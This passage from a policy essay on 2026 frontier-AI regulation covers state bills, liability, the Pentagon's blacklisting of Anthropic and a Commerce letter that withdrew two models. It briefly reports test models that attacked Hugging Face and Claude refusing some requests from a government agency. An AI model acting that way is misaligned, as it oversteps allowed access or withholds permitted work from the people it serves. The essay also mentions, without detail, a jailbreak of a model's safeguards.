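On 7 December 2026 Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which her official page calls *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026). The Assembly speaker is a co-author. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, thinks AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what SB 53 should have been, and expects something similar to pass.

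### Election money and attempts to override the states

The industry also tried to influence who makes the laws. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, the network of pro-AI campaign funds. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour regulation. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to support Wiener's campaign.

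The results of individual races are a poor measure of this spending, because much of its value lies in worrying legislators it did not target. By that standard it had not worked in California, where the leader of the Assembly put his name to a stricter bill five weeks after the November elections.

Opponents of state laws have also asked the federal government to override them. One attempt failed in 2025 when 99 senators voted against it. That December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the federal government would have to win in court or persuade Congress to override it.

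The current proposal in Congress is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that has not been formally introduced. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that it would suspend state and local laws on developing AI models for three years. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that it would also require an independent assessment of developers, the protection that California gave up in 2025. Safety campaigners would have to decide whether to accept this trade. A well-written national audit requirement could be worth more than three years of state laws, but campaigners would lose out if lobbyists got it removed and the suspension stayed.

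Without a federal law, the strictest states may set the standard for everyone. The GW centre expects many developers to follow the strictest common rules wherever they operate, because a company rarely trains one model for New York and another for Texas.

### Liability and insurance

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator knows which precautions are best. State officials are now trying to hold OpenAI liable. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight attorneys general sued it on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users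 and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

These cases suit a court because they involve specific alleged victims and a judge can set damages for what happened to them. The cases could make chatbots safer for teenagers without affecting how OpenAI tests a model that can hack. California's suit over the July incident is more relevant to catastrophic risk because the state is asking a court to make OpenAI change its testing before a worse accident happens.

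Liability becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible harm grows beyond what a company owns, because the company cannot pay out more than that. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay the full damages "judgment-proof". Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer worth $1 trillion could spend $3 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would reduce society's expected loss by $10 billion. But the company can lose no more than its own $1 trillion, so its expected loss would fall by $1 billion, which is less than the precaution costs. A company that cares only about money would not pay for it.

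Insurance could correct part of this. An insurer that had to cover the larger loss could inspect the developer, charge it more for carelessness or refuse to cover it. But insurance could also make matters worse, because an insured company has less to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that insurance is most likely to do more good than harm for catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, because customers do little to punish companies for those. Ordinary policies usually exclude such losses, so Trout proposes requiring a few major developers to buy catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, though the company did not fund the research.

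A joint insurer would give rival developers a shared interest in one another's safety. But the risk of extinction would not raise premiums, because nobody would be left to file a claim. Insurance can therefore reduce existential risk only where the same precautions also prevent smaller disasters. Better containment of test models probably reduces both risks, but research on controlling AI far more capable than today's might not reduce the claims the insurer expects to pay.

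### Limits on development itself

Some legislators want to ban the most dangerous work outright. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Casar now prioritizes a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason magazine, 2026).

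Reason objects that the list of precursors would cover systems people already use. A ban that took effect only once superintelligence existed would come too late, so the drafters must rely on earlier warning signs, which harmless systems may share.

The other main objection is about foreign rivals. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that Trump puts the American lead over China at about a year and fears losing it. Even Wiener, who wants development to slow, has not called for a full pause, because anyone can download capable open models, many of them from abroad.

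Supporters can answer that no country would benefit from building a machine nobody can control. A ban would also bind all the leading American developers at once, so one could not take over work that another had to stop. If Trump's estimate is right, a purely American ban would delay superintelligence by roughly a year. I think that delay would be valuable mainly if governments used it to reach an agreement with China.

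California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on the same day as AB 1. His bill would restrict how much computing power companies can use for AI research done by AI, set minimum spending on safety, and could cap how fast capabilities advance. Another bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium. Mowshowitz supports SB 27 but admits that a year ago he would have thought it too likely to go wrong.

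### What the laws have changed

Frontier developers must now publish documents that they used to publish voluntarily. The laws have changed developers' obligations more than their conduct, since most had frameworks before any of the laws took effect. No developer is known to have delayed or withdrawn a model because of SB 53 or the EU's rules. The laws' effect is hard to isolate because one published framework can satisfy California, the EU and the company's own customers.

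A statute should last longer than a company policy such as Anthropic's, which the company could change whenever it chose. SB 53 will stay in force until legislators repeal it, Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. But the law is only a year old, and the people behind all three threats are backed by money or federal power.

The laws limit substitution because they apply to every large developer that sells in these markets, including foreign ones. They are weaker on the size of each concession. In the model from the first section, a law that binds every developer keeps *s* low, but total risk hardly falls if *r* is close to zero. Publishing a plan removes little risk unless somebody reads it and can act on what they learn.

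From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report on what whistleblowers have disclosed. If those reports are nearly empty after a year like 2026, legislators will have a strong argument for AB 1.

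## US government orders to AI companies in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice acted against the frontier developer Anthropic within hours, using laws that Congress had passed for other purposes. California, by contrast, took more than a year and a half to turn Senator Wiener's first proposal into a much weaker law. In February the federal government cut off Anthropic because the company would not drop two limits on military use of its models. In June it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models because officials thought they were too easy to misuse.

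### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms let them use Claude for cyberattacks and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not at first regard those limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

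That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either name it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

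Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though he gave some six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and he formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March. Yet on 4 March the Pentagon's negotiator wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close here".

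OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Despite protests from its staff, Google later accepted the "any lawful use" terms that Anthropic had refused. These rivals strengthened the pressure on Anthropic, because the Pentagon could punish it and still buy advanced AI. Rivals usually weaken pressure on a single developer by taking over its work.

In the yielding model, *p* was close to 1 because Hegseth had announced both the penalty and the deadline. Anthropic could afford to lose a $200 million contract, but it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A company that cared only about money would probably have signed. Anthropic either valued the two limits very highly or underestimated *L*. Underestimating *L* would be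 understandable, because Hegseth's ban on contractors went well beyond his legal authority.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. One law, Section 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an adversary might sabotage them. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives him a similar power.

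Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, less than three weeks after Anthropic sued, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic under Section 3252. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them. She struck down the designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

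The federal appeals court in Washington, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

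The majority's worry about reliability has some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A general could reasonably want a model that would not do that. This is a reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude in its civilian work.

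On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Other companies evidently share this worry, since four technology trade groups had already filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of military contracts, but Lin's ruling protects the company's other business.

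### A voluntary order in June

Some agencies wanted Anthropic's technology throughout the dispute. In April the company told officials what its Mythos model could do, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model within weeks. Mythos also prompted a policy change on 2 June, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, asking AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release.

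The Council on Foreign Relations describes this as a cybersecurity review, for which companies would voluntarily provide access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order starts to build a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which a licensing system would need.

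That test may leave out part of the danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a shift from AI safety, such as whether models act on human values, to security against threats like cyberattacks. A review focused on security could find that a model would help a hacker but miss signs that its developer might lose control of it.

Just Security argued that courts would quickly block any attempt to turn the order into a compulsory permit system, because Trump had not based the order on a law that allowed one. Ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department turned to export control law instead.

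### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. The order covered foreign nationals abroad, in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. The company therefore withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

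A partial ban was impractical because each foreign user who got past a nationality check could count as a breach of export law. If a hypothetical service had 20 million foreign users, a check that caught 99% of them would still miss 200,000.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) reports that the White House also worried about Chinese access to Mythos 5.

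Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that officials had used no formal test or agreed threshold, which makes it hard to tell who was right. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. Hegseth also celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon, which made it look less like a neutral technical decision.

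The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The department had allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 a few days earlier. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, now went to an older model, Opus 4.8.

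### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, so the request delayed the broad launch by about twelve days.

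The government reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers, who may read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice to Britain, whose AI Security Institute did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its launch in September. In November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

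Conner also wrote the analysis for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and argues in it that the framework is voluntary "in name only". No company has to take part, but every company saw what happened to Anthropic. The government's request clearly caused OpenAI's limited release, since OpenAI gave that as its reason at the time. It is unknown whether OpenAI would have agreed as readily before 12 June, but the timing supports Conner's argument.

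### Why the orders worked so fast

The table sets out the powers that officials used or threatened to use.

| Legal basis | What it allows | Use in 2026 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 | The Pentagon can exclude a supplier from sensitive systems | Hegseth designated Anthropic in March | Judge Lin struck the designation down in August |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Much the same | Hegseth made a second designation | An appeals court upheld it in September; Anthropic wants a rehearing |
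| Defense Production Act | The government can compel a company to supply it | Hegseth threatened to use it | He did not carry out the threat |
| Export Control Reform Act | Commerce can require a licence for an export | Anthropic withdrew two models in June | Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days |
| Executive Order 14409 | The government can ask for early access to models | Officials wrote a voluntary framework | They have not published it |

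A new federal regulation normally requires a period of public comment. Commerce avoided this by sending an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes that nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

The letter also suited its target, because Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls and could switch them off in an evening. Its managers are also subject to US law, which makes it a crime to break export controls deliberately. There are so few frontier developers that a handful of letters would reach nearly all the American ones. The same method would work badly on 200 DNA makers spread around the world. It would also fail with open models, whose weights anyone can download. Khawam (2026) notes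 in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

The letter's legality is doubtful. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But Fable's users send questions and receive answers without ever seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department itself has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

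Commerce could respond that foreign developers copy American models by training their own on large numbers of the American models' answers, a technique called distillation. But the rule on releases to foreigners exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer should not count as a controlled release just because developers can use it for distillation.

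These doubts made little difference in June. Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in court on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic had to comply before a court could rule. In the Pentagon dispute, Lin issued a temporary order 17 days after Anthropic sued. If Anthropic had challenged the June letter on the day it arrived and won as quickly, it would have regained its models only about a day sooner. The other Pentagon designation stayed in force throughout, because the appeals court refused to suspend it.

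### Chips as a slower lever

The government also has some control over the hardware that AI needs. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. US export law applies to many chips and machines made abroad because they depend on American technology.

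Since October 2022 the United States has used this position to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, although it has changed the rules several times. The results are hard to measure. The Center for American Progress says American developers have a clear lead, and Trump puts it at about a year, but Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also building frontier models. The controls may have widened the gap, but they cannot explain all of it, because American developers were already ahead in 2022 and have had far more money to spend.

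Chinese developers also have ways to make up for missing chips. One is to distill a rival's models, which gives a developer some of the benefit of the rival's computing power. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of doing this to its models. Developers can also rent chips in another country instead of importing them. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to such remote access.

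A government could in principle also use chips to restrain domestic developers, by denying new chips to any company that refused outside testing. This would work more slowly than the June letter because a developer would keep the chips it already had. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled during 2025, so a developer that began the year level with OpenAI and received no more chips would have ended it with 22% as much computing power as OpenAI. It would have fallen behind in training new models but could have kept running its existing ones. The US government has so far used chip controls to hold back foreign competitors, not to make American developers more careful.

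### Power without rules

The most serious objection is that a government can use these powers to make a company drop its safety limits as easily as to make it reduce its risks. Anthropic's two limits had little to do with extinction. But another developer might refuse to let the military use a model it could not reliably control, and its managers would remember that Anthropic's refusal cost billions. In the yielding model, such punishment raises the cost of keeping a safety limit.

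Without published standards, outsiders cannot tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who approves models from a company his family has invested in and blocks a competitor's. It gives no example of this happening, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The June letter would be easier to defend if Commerce had tested several companies' models and published the results.

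Few of the critics object to the government having such a power. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had proposed letting officials block models that outside tests showed to be unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process and proportionate remedies, which leaves officials with only emergency controls and private pressure. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to public disclosure and court review. These conditions would slow the government a little, but where a model posed an immediate danger, a law could let officials act first and require them to justify the order within days.

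### Rivals beyond Washington's reach

US orders do not bind Chinese developers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that restrictions on releases and exports could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing models abroad. CEPA, a US think tank that works on Europe, argues that the June withdrawal angered Europeans and hurt the security specialists who were using the models to defend against hackers. An 18-day interruption can't have made many customers switch by itself, but foreign companies now know that Washington can cut off an American model overnight. That makes Chinese open models, which they can run themselves, more attractive.

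China's government has not opposed all restraint, and by late September Xi Jinping appeared more concerned about AI's dangers than Trump did. The AI incident channel the two countries agreed on that month could help during an emergency, but it does not require either country to hold back a model. If the two governments agreed on limits, powers like the Commerce Department's would help the US enforce its side.

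### What the orders changed

The June letter changed a developer's conduct more visibly than any other pressure on an AI company. It clearly caused the withdrawal of two leading models, which lasted 18 days. Anthropic's security commitments may have lasted longer, but they are harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI, at least, has continued to consult officials before releases since the dispute ended, though under an unpublished policy that any US president could drop.

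Restricting access to Fable probably reduced catastrophic risk only slightly. Models that can hack are dangerous, but if Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, an attacker who lost access to Fable could use a rival's model instead. Commerce could have limited this substitution by applying the same test to every American developer. Restricting customers' access also does nothing about models that a company is still testing, such as those that attacked Hugging Face in July.

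The Pentagon failed to make Anthropic drop either limit, and the company gave up the work. Anthropic's competitors did sign the agreements the Pentagon wanted, although they might have done so without seeing a rival punished. Those agreements are still in force, and the courts are still considering the designation. Its effect on catastrophic risk is indirect and probably harmful, because it showed developers that a safety limit can cost them far more than the contract in dispute.
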